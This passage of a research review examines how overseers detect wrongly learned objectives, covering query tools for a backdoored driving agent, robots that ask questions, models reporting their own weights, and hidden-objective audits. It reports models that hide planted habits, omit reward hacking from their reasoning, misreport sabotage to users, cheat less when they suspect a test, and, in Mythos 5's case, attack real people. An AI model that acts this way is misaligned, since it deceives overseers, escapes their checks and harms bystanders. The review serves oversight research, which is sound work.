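| Score went down | 0 students | 3 students |
| Average number of clips watched in the last task | 30 | 47 |

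### Looking for cases that could prove a guess wrong

The students' comments and actions suggest why the query group improved. One student began with two ideas: that the car went wrong when it was above another car in lane 2, or when it was above another car in any lane. The student first asked for clips of the car above another car in lane 2 and saw it lose control. Both ideas predict this, so the student then looked for clips of the same situation in other lanes. The student also considered and rejected the idea that being in lane 2 was enough by itself.

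| Situation in the clip | If the trigger is being above a car | If the trigger is lane 2 | If the trigger is both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2, above a car | Tries to crash | Tries to crash | Tries to crash |
| Another lane, above a car | Tries to crash | Drives normally | Drives normally |
| Lane 2, not above a car | Drives normally | Tries to crash | Drives normally |

An overseer would gain no information from clips of the first kind, no matter how many they watched. Each of the other two situations can prove an idea wrong. They also follow Mill's method of difference, since each changes one circumstance and keeps the other the same.

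The students with the video summary often had the right idea but could not find clips to test it. The clips tended to show moments just before a crash and did not always include the trigger. Three of the five students dropped the exact trigger in favor of a more general answer that was only partly right. One said that even a hundred videos would not help, because "I need to refute."

Being able to ask questions did not guarantee success. Four people, half the ASQ-IT group, did not give the exact trigger as their final answer, including two students who made seven and eight queries. One of the four had identified it at some point but did not settle on it, and one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. But one of those who succeeded started with the unrelated idea that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and found the exact trigger after nine queries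 and 72 clips.

Asking questions may also have affected which triggers people considered. Three ASQ-IT users suggested triggers unlike any in the earlier task, such as the car's speed, while the summary group stayed close to the examples they had seen. The real trigger resembled those examples, which may help explain why the summary group's first suggestions were better. A wider range of ideas could be more useful when the fault is unfamiliar, but with so few students, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

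### How strong is this evidence?

The experiment is too small to show that ASQ-IT caused the better results. Even if the same five students would have given the exact trigger as their final answer with either tool, dividing the 13 students at random would put at least four of those five in the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time.

The change in scores is also hard to interpret. The summary group started ahead, so it had less room to improve, and anyone who started with a score of 2 had to move up or down. But the scoring does not explain the whole decline. A student who chose at random between one exact and one partly correct suggestion would still score 2 on average. The summary group's final average was only 1.4, although with five members this could easily be bad luck.

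The two groups did not have the same information either. ASQ-IT users could search the whole recording, while the others had only 40 clips. A control with matched content might have been a page of clips sorted by lane and position, like the rows of the table above, which would have let readers rule out wrong ideas without asking anything. Whoever made the page would have needed to know that lane and position mattered, but the expert who wrote ASQ-IT's menus needed to know that too. The trigger was a combination of two menu options, so the menus gave students the terms they needed to describe it.

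The paper's first author interviewed every student, encouraged them to think aloud and sometimes clarified how the tool worked. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewer probably influenced the students, but argue that the comparison is still valid because this applied to both groups. It would not be valid if the interviewer, who had helped build ASQ-IT, unintentionally encouraged its users more.

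Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not show whether people can find a wrongly learned preference. The faulty car switched from good driving to terrible driving. The students knew it had a fault and what the fault looked like, so they only had to find out when it occurred. The coffee robot's weights never change, and its owner may have no reason to suspect them. To discover the missing weight, the owner would need to find clips in which the robot could have avoided the laptop by taking a slightly longer path, and see that it never did. This condition is harder to turn into a predicate than the lane a car is in, because it describes a path the robot did not take.

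ASQ-IT shows what the agent did in a given situation and leaves the user to work out why. Users can compare clips from two queries, and some students wanted to see the results side by side. An advantage of this approach is that users see real behaviour rather than an explanation of the agent's reasons that could be false. However, ASQ-IT can only find situations that are already in its recording. If nobody has recorded the coffee robot near a laptop, no query will show what it does there.

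### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people try to find a wrongly learned reward, some by questioning the agent and others by studying a fixed explanation that contains the same information. Several projects include some but not all of these elements.

Some existing tools answer something like a contrastive question. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in an earlier version of *ASQ-IT*, mention debugging tools that let people ask a limited set of questions, such as why an agent did not choose an alternative action. In one, by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, the user pauses a video of the agent and asks about its choice at that moment. Amitai and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a user could find a suspicious clip with ASQ-IT and then ask about a decision in it.

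*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool for groups of language-model agents that work together. The user can go back to an earlier point, edit an agent's message and see what changes. Every participant edited at least one message during a 30-minute session, and they rated this ability the tool's most helpful feature. Editing messages is another way to look for evidence against a guess, and it can create situations that no recording contains. But participants were trying to get the agents to answer a question correctly, not to find out what the agents were aiming at.

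Other experiments have the right kind of fault but don't let the overseer ask questions. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people gave an agent feedback and then judged whether its behaviour had improved, since feedback can also make an agent worse. The study compared four approaches: showing no demonstrations, showing both versions of the agent in the same situations, showing them in random situations, and showing them in situations chosen to bring out the contrast. The researchers' method always determined what people saw.

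Chen and colleagues mention a study by Marks and colleagues that is closer to this subject. The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, and separate teams tried to discover it by prompting the model and examining its internal workings. Marks and colleagues tested whether such an audit was feasible, but did not compare conversation with a written explanation.

Merker and colleagues study a coffee robot with the kind of misaligned reward that an overseer would need to find. In their experiments, though, the robot identifies the features it may have learned wrongly and asks the person for help. The researchers then measure how much the robot's reward improves, not whether the person could have found the error by asking.

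## What does a person learn when the system asks the questions?

The coffee robot asks its owner to choose between two paths so that it can learn what the owner wants, but the owner can also learn about the robot from the question. If one path passes the laptop and the other avoids it, the robot apparently hasn't learned yet whether to avoid laptops. An owner who notices this can correct the robot without having to think of a question.

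*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that people can teach an agent best if they keep track of what it currently believes about the reward. That may be too hard for them, so the paper suggests that the agent report its beliefs back. The agent can do this through the questions it chooses or by saying what it is unsure about. Neither method reveals an error that the agent has no reason to doubt.

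### What a question reveals

A question that is useful to the robot can mislead the person. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. If it picks the question with the highest expected information gain, it may show one path that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never stacks them. The person may wrongly conclude that the robot is still unsure about stacking.

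The researchers model this inference. Suppose the robot plans the best path for each set of weights it still considers plausible. The average of each feature over these paths shows what the robot has learned to do, and the spread (the standard deviation) shows how unsure it is. The researchers call this list of averages and spreads z. The person can't see z, but expects the robot's questions to resemble it:

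P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the averages and spreads of the features in the paths shown, and the double bars measure how far they are from z. In the paper's example, z contains an average of 0 and a spread of 0 for the robot's distance from the stack, and an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for its height. If the robot shows two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches z exactly and the formula gives exp(0) = 1. If instead one path stacks them at height 0 and the other misses the stack by 1 at height 1, all the averages and spreads are 0.5, the squared distance from z is 0.54, and the formula gives about 0.58. The person will tend to believe that the robot is unsure about both features, because this question fits that belief better.

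The most revealing question is the one that makes the person most confident of the true z, but the answer may teach the robot very little. The researchers therefore combine the two aims:

Value of a question = information gain + λ × the person's belief in the true z

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to revealing what it has learned when it chooses a question. As the robot learns, it has less left to find out, so its questions gradually come to serve only to reveal what it has learned. The researchers prove this for people whose preferences don't change and who answer consistently.

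The researchers then simulated 100 people in each of two settings. These people learned no more about the robot from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no faster from purely revealing questions than from random ones. With the combined rule, the robot learned as quickly as with informative questions and also kept people informed. But the simulated people interpreted questions using the researchers' own formula, so this result doesn't show that real people would interpret them that way.

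### Do real people draw the right conclusions?

In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions meant to reveal what it had learned, then rated how well it had learned each of three preferences. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences it had not yet learned. A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied several features at once and questions that varied only one, but people might lose track with more than three features.

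Habibian and colleagues compared the combined rule with purely informative questions in two studies, each with ten people teaching a real robot arm. In the first study, people found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and more focused, but they saw no significant difference in how well the robot's final behaviour matched their preferences.

The second study came closer to an overseer's task. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and how far back to place it. Without telling the participants, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. After twelve combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the other two but not the cup.

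In another task, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had typically learned their preferences after two to four questions. Those who got informative questions never felt confident enough to deploy it and answered all twelve. With combined questions, participants deployed it after about six.

People can therefore spot a gap in a robot's learning from its questions alone. However, this robot was still unsure about the cup, and its choice of paths could show that. A robot that was confident about the wrong cup would tend to pick up that cup in both paths. Likewise, a coffee robot that was sure laptops don't matter might offer two paths that both run past the laptop. An owner could notice what the two paths have in common, but being asked to choose between them draws attention to how they differ. Habibian and colleagues did not test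 whether people notice a mistake that appears in both paths, or whether they would refuse to deploy a robot that had confidently learned the wrong thing.

### How a robot finds gaps in its lessons

The robot in Merker and colleagues' May 2026 paper uses words. To say what it is unsure about, it first has to work out which features its teacher neglected. People who pay attention to a feature keep it fairly constant from one demonstration to the next, while a neglected feature tends to vary. The method has six steps:

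1. A language model removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with that of simulated teachers, some of whom attended to the feature and some of whom ignored it. This is necessary because some features naturally vary more than others.
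4. It calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. This is called Bayesian model selection.
5. It names the features in that set, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. It learns a new reward from all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

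The fourth step multiplies one probability per feature. Suppose there are only two features and every set is equally probable beforehand. The observed variation in tilt has a probability of 0.9 if the teacher attended to tilt and 0.1 if not. The variation in nearness to the laptop has a probability of 0.1 if the teacher attended to it and 0.8 if not. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

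| Neglected features | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 10% |
| Nearness to laptop | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 80% |
| Tilt | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1% |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 9% |

The robot would have to ask about the laptop because it can't tell from the variation whether the teacher was indifferent to laptops or just busy.

### Watching the robot or hearing what it is unsure about

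Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug. Everyone knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics, and away from people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried the mug the way it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

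The researchers expected that naming the feature would lead to better rewards, take less mental effort and be the most popular. Only the first prediction held up:

| | Request only | Watching the robot first | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

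The reward score differs by 1 between the worst available path and the best, so the improvement was small, though statistically significant (p < 0.001). It also depended on the special weighting in the sixth step of the method. When the researchers gave the old and new demonstrations equal weight, the score in the third condition fell by 0.017, much as it did in the other two. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from the robot knowing what the person had been trying to show it.

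How people responded after watching the robot matters more for oversight. They often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn and emphasised something else in their demonstrations, even though the researchers had told them that the robot was bad at the task and reminded them of all four objectives. An overseer usually has neither advantage. When the robot named the feature, people overwhelmingly emphasised the right one, but the researchers had made sure that the name was always correct. The study therefore shows that a correct diagnosis helps people teach the robot, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would reach one with a real teacher.

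Even a correct name could confuse people. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far away as possible. Others brought it closer than before, to show what a safe working distance was. They might have cleared this up by asking the robot a question such as "Do you mean how close is too close?", but it couldn't answer questions.

### Better questions and explained questions

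In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons, so people only had to choose between two paths. The study separated the possible benefits of asking better questions from those of explaining the questions.

To ask better questions, the robot first corrects what it inferred from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about features the teacher attended to, discards what it learned about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it picks pairs of paths that differ on those features. To explain its questions, the robot names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it.

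Twelve people tried all four combinations: ordinary or better questions, with or without an explanation. They watched simulated paths on a screen and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The table shows the average effect of each change:

| | Better questions | Explaining the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward | Improved (p < 0.001) | Improved (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of answering | No significant effect (p = 0.166) | Easier (p = 0.002) |
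| Understanding what the questions were for | No significant effect (p = 0.382) | Improved (p = 0.026) |
| Feeling that the questions covered what mattered | No significant effect (p = 0.323) | No significant effect (p = 0.113) |
| Workload | No effect (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |

Each change alone improved the reward by about the same amount, and the two together improved it most. The better questions helped the robot, but people did not find them significantly easier to understand, even though the paths differed on exactly the feature the robot was unsure about. People found the questions easier to understand when a single sentence named that feature. These results agree with Habibian and colleagues' finding that questions chosen to inform the robot don't automatically reveal what it knows.

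The study is small, and the researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis. They measured understanding by asking people whether they understood the questions, and did not test what people knew about the robot's reward.

Explanations also have a drawback. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, explained questions helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The simulated people considered only the named feature, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One real participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

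### What the robot won't ask about

Merker and colleagues' method has the system ask about features its training neglected, which it might otherwise confidently and wrongly conclude don't matter. In one demonstration, a robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen after lessons that didn't adequately cover the distance to a cat. Even after asking ten ordinary questions, it carried the knife much closer to the cat than a robot that had asked better ones.

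The method would miss other errors. If the laptop always stood beside the longest route, a teacher who only cared about short paths would also keep a steady distance from the laptop, and the robot would find no sign that the teacher was ignoring it. The first step can also remove a feature that matters to an unusual owner, because the researchers told the language model to reject a feature when in doubt. The method also can't detect whether a teacher is ignoring the laptop if the robot has no feature for laptops.

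Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, describe a similar problem in programs that sort examples into classes. Such a program usually asks about the examples it is least sure of, so it never asks about its confident mistakes. If it also explains its answers to those questions, the person hears only about the areas the program already finds difficult and may overestimate how well it handles the rest. The researchers call this narrative bias. In one test, the program had to find 25 clusters of red points among blue ones. Most of its first 140 questions were about points around the red clusters it already knew, and it ignored the others.

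The proposed remedy is to let the person choose the examples. The program summarises all its behaviour in a short list of rules, usually between 5 and 30, and the person looks for a wrong rule and supplies a counterexample. On the red clusters, the program's average score with this method was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at best 0.55 when the program chose the examples. But the people were simulated, knew every right answer, and usually picked the worst rule to correct. A real overseer might see nothing wrong with a rule such as "take the shortest level path".

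For the coffee robot, the two directions of questioning would work as follows:

| What the robot has learned | Would it ask about laptops? | Could the overseer find the error by asking? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a laptop feature and is unsure of the weight | Yes | Yes, if they think of laptops |
| It has a laptop feature and is confident that the weight is zero | No | Yes, if they think of laptops |
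| It has no laptop feature | No | Yes, by asking it to choose between paths near a laptop, if they think of laptops |

The robot's questions help most in the first case, because they can alert an overseer who would never have thought of laptops. In the other two cases, an overseer who waits for the robot to ask may take its silence as a good sign.

### Could both sides ask?

A mixed exchange could cover more of these cases. The robot would have to name what it is unsure about and also show what it considers settled, because its confident errors are among the things it considers settled. The overseer would need to be able to ask about anything, including features not on the robot's list. Someone or something else would have to suggest features neither side has considered. The two would also need a rule for whose turn it is. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that the program should normally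 ask, and that the person should take over at regular intervals, on request, or when the program's questions stop making much difference. They left this for future research. Merker and colleagues propose a simpler exchange, also untested, in which the robot first asks whether a feature matters at all and only then requests demonstrations.

Researchers have tested parts of such an exchange. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chat system that learns what a person means by "respectful" behaviour in a simulated orchard. After the person has judged a few examples, a language model guesses which features mattered to them, such as whether the agent stayed on its own land, and suggests others, such as whether it stole apples. The person can correct the guess or adopt a suggestion. The suggestions could help an overseer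 who has not thought of the right feature.

The system predicted 21 people's later judgements with an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version that used only their first answers (guessing would give 50%). The suggestions may not account for the whole difference, because the full system also asked about the examples it was least sure of, and the other version did not have those answers.

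*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which information flows both ways throughout between a human commander and three robot scouts. The scouts look for a safe route across an unknown map, but only the commander knows how much weight to give to speed, exploration, collecting resources and investigating suspicious devices. In each round, every scout proposes a move and explains it, and the commander accepts or rejects the proposal. The scouts then update their estimate of the commander's priorities, partly by considering why the commander gave that feedback rather than some other.

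Yuan and colleagues report that the scouts learned people's priorities during the game and that people could follow what the scouts had learned. However, some explanations that helped people work with the scouts did not improve people's impression of how well the scouts understood them. The commander also couldn't ask questions, so a commander who suspected that the scouts were undervaluing speed could reject a slow route but not ask why they had chosen it over a faster one. No published experiment seems to let both sides question each other freely and test whether the person finds a wrong objective.

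## Can a language model's answers about its own objective be believed?

The coffee robot can answer a question about its objective by looking up its weights and subtracting one path's score from another's, but a language model has no list of objective weights to consult. If a user asks why it recommended one flat rather than another, the model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the recommendation, one word at a time, using patterns it learned in training. Training also shapes how the model talks about itself, because developers reward the answers people like on that subject too. The explanation may describe what led to the recommendation, or it may only resemble the reasons a sensible person would give.

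Training can change what a model says about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden habits, such as flattering every user or making up citations. At first, the models often admitted their habits when asked. After being trained not to, they admitted them much less often but still had them. Developers could produce a similar effect by accident if the people who rate a model's answers prefer "I'm always careful around electronics" to "I ignore laptops".

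### Models that report their own weights

Some self-reports carry information. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave language models preferences that the researchers knew exactly, then asked the models to state them. They invented 100 characters who each choose between two things of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. Each character's options differ on the same five attributes, which for flats include floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100 for that character, who picks the option with the higher weighted sum. The weighted sum is the same kind of reward function as the coffee robot's.

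Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training examples. They were also random, so the models couldn't infer them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and worked out which weights best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models ten times for each character how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers. Because the conversations were separate, a model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The table shows how closely various weights correlated with the ones the models actually used, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

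| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers set | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported by the original model, without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The extra training also somewhat improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had deliberately given them.

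These correlations are impressive for a system that nobody designed to report its weights, but the reports are still imprecise. A correlation of 0.54 means that using the report reduces the typical error in guessing a weight by only about 16%, and a correlation of 0.74 means a reduction of about 33%. An overseer could learn roughly what a model's objective is from such reports, but should not rely on any single reported weight.

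The experiment was also easier than an overseer's task. The models had no incentive to misreport their weights, and the questions listed all five attributes, so nobody had to think of the one that mattered. Training a model in self-report also requires examples with known right answers, which developers don't have for an objective that went wrong unnoticed. They would have to hope that practice on known preferences carries over to unknown ones. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better or worse at self-report.

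Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models look inward to find their weights, and they discuss two earlier experiments that show why this is hard to establish. In one, by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own answers better than other models could. But a model might do this by silently working out its answer and describing it, without knowing its reasons for that answer. In the other, Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Learning to take risks may also have taught them to describe themselves that way. An accurate report is useful to an overseer however the model produces it, but knowing the mechanism would help to predict when reports will stop being accurate.

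### When words and actions diverge

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. An accident in July 2026 exposed a similar gap in a language model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model when the model tried to launch a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

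The direct question was about consequences, so the model never promised not to attack. But an overseer who heard it describe the harm correctly would expect it to hold back. While carrying out the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. If an overseer had asked "Why did you attack?", the model might therefore have answered that the people weren't real. That answer would not show whether the model had acted on that belief or had produced it as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

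Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can also leave out what influenced the answer, though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code suggesting that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

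Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

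| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, when its solutions showed it was getting worse. In a similar run without the misplaced penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the first model stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Interactive questioning carries the same risk. If developers train a model whenever its answers reveal a bad objective, the training may remove those answers without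 removing the objective.

A model's private reasoning can also differ from what it tells people. AISI had several Anthropic models continue tasks in which the earlier reasoning had included plans for sabotage. When a model continued the sabotage, the researchers compared its reasoning with its account to the user. The two differed in 65% of such cases for Mythos Preview, compared with between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know the cause of the difference. So one model's honesty seems to be poor evidence of another's, even when the same company made both.

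### Audits for a hidden objective

In the audit by Marks and colleagues mentioned earlier, which Anthropic ran in March 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit known biases in reward models. The researchers had also trained the model not to reveal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it.

Conversation does not seem to explain the successful teams' results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. The successful teams could also examine the model's behaviour and internal workings. Because only one team failed, the audit can't show that the task is impossible without training data, but it suggests that talking to a model that has learned to keep quiet about its objective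 is a weak method by itself.

*AuditBench* allows a more systematic comparison. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden habits, which the researchers planted with different kinds of training. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model over several turns, and in most versions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any was right. They repeated each investigation 16 times.

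| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write many messages from the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

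Investigators using only chat found about a third of the hidden habits, even when allowed ten guesses. The models rarely admitted to their habits, so most of these discoveries came from watching how they behaved in conversation. A model that flatters everyone will also flatter the investigator, but habits that appear only in special circumstances were harder to find. One model gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, and investigators limited to chat rarely discovered this.

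The tool that has a model write the user's messages solved that case. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the habit in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Once it had found the right foil, the investigator could answer the question "Why do you praise this person's work rather than that person's?" by comparing the replies, without asking the model for its reasons.

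Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with models that were easier to investigate, raising the average success rate in one group from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made results slightly worse when the researchers had used a stronger method to train the model not to admit its habit. None did as well overall as the best tools that work from outside the model. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but missed its meaning. In one case, the model's habit was to write code that gave the expected answers to specific tests without solving the problem. An internal tool pointed to the format of test cases in programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this habit. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that coming up with the right guess is hard, although checking a guess is easy.

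The version with summaries comes closest to comparing questions with a fixed explanation. A separate program held a standard set of conversations with each model, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones. With these summaries, the investigator discovered in 41 of 64 attempts that a model gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it discovered a model's strong concern for animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 with chat alone. Investigators who read the summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these investigators used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Reading a report can evidently replace useful questioning. However, the standard conversations were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so summaries of more relevant conversations might have worked better.

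*AuditBench* is limited evidence about overseers. The investigator was a fairly small language model, and people might ask better questions. The researchers also planted each habit with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually. On the other hand, they trained the models to withhold the truth, and a model that has simply learned the wrong preferences may not tend to do so.

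Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model from the 2025 audit with a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Automated investigators found the cause of the model's behaviour more often with this tool than without it, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. Access to the model's internal activity, rather than better questioning, took the place of that data.

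### What follow-up questions can add

A second question can test the answer to the first. The simplest way is to ask the same thing in different words. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the overseer has learned not to rely on them. Agreement is less informative. Suppose a language model controls the coffee robot and reports its weight for nearness to the laptop. Its answers may vary randomly, and they may also all be wrong in the same direction:

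typical error of the average² = shared error² + random error² / number of answers

In a hypothetical case, the true weight is 0 and the answers centre on −3 with a random error of 2. A single answer is typically wrong by √(9 + 4), or about 3.6, and the average of ten answers by √(9 + 0.4), or about 3.1. Most of the ten answers would indicate that the robot avoids laptops, so the overseer would be more confident but almost as wrong as before. Plunkett and colleagues also averaged ten answers for each character, which could reduce only the random part of the error.

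Rewording a question is more useful for testing whether the answer depends on what the asker seems to want. An overseer could ask "You keep away from electronics, don't you?" in one conversation and "You don't let electronics slow you down, do you?" in another. If the model says yes both times, it is agreeing with whatever the question suggests. An admission of fault deserves as much suspicion as a denial. In *AuditBench*, the internal adjustment meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then wasted effort on these false leads.

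Follow-up questions are most useful when they turn a vague account into a prediction that could fail. Suppose the robot says it cares about laptops and, when the overseer asks how much, replies that one unit of nearness counts as much as three units of length. It should then accept a detour of three extra units to avoid two units of nearness, since the detour adds 3 points of penalty for length and removes 6 for nearness. The overseer can set up a table that offers this choice. If the robot repeatedly goes past the laptop, its account is wrong, even if it sounded consistent. The overseer should run this test in a new session, because a model that has just said it cares about laptops may act accordingly while that statement is still in its context.

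Even so, checks on behaviour can miss things when the behaviour is complicated. AISI built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests, but treats the results as a minimum because the monitor may have overlooked some attempts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a self-described very tentative blog post, peralice (2026) reports nearly missing some cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model had said that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and its account was so convincing that the grading program's warnings at first looked like errors.

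### Models that suspect a test

Comparing a model's answers with its behaviour works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Current models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

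A model may consider that it is being tested without acting differently, so Anthropic also looks for signs that the thought changed what the model did. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each test conversation, and another model judges whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's figures, in which the judge found this influence in 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the behaviour changed or whether it changed for better or worse.

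A small experiment by peralice gives some idea of the size of the effect. It gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, but other evidence is consistent with the result. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes removing the passages in which a model reasoned that it was in a test, after which the model engaged in more covert behaviour.

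Suspecting that a situation is simulated does not always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

A model can also adjust its answers without believing that it is in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how one will be judged. A model might follow instructions only because a monitor could catch it if it didn't, whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Interactive questioning is especially vulnerable to this because a contrastive question reveals the overseer's concern. A model that wants to appear safe could give a reassuring answer and then choose the other path next time so that its behaviour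 matches its answer.

### Putting internal activity into words

Apollo Research (2026) argues that more capable models are likely to become better at hiding that they have recognised a test, which makes evidence from behaviour harder to interpret. One response is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each step produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two further copies of the model to work with these lists. The first turns an activation into a short description in ordinary language. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Both learn from the same measure of success:

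fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation / average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 would mean that the activations could be reconstructed perfectly from the description. The tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions captured much but not all of what was in the activations.

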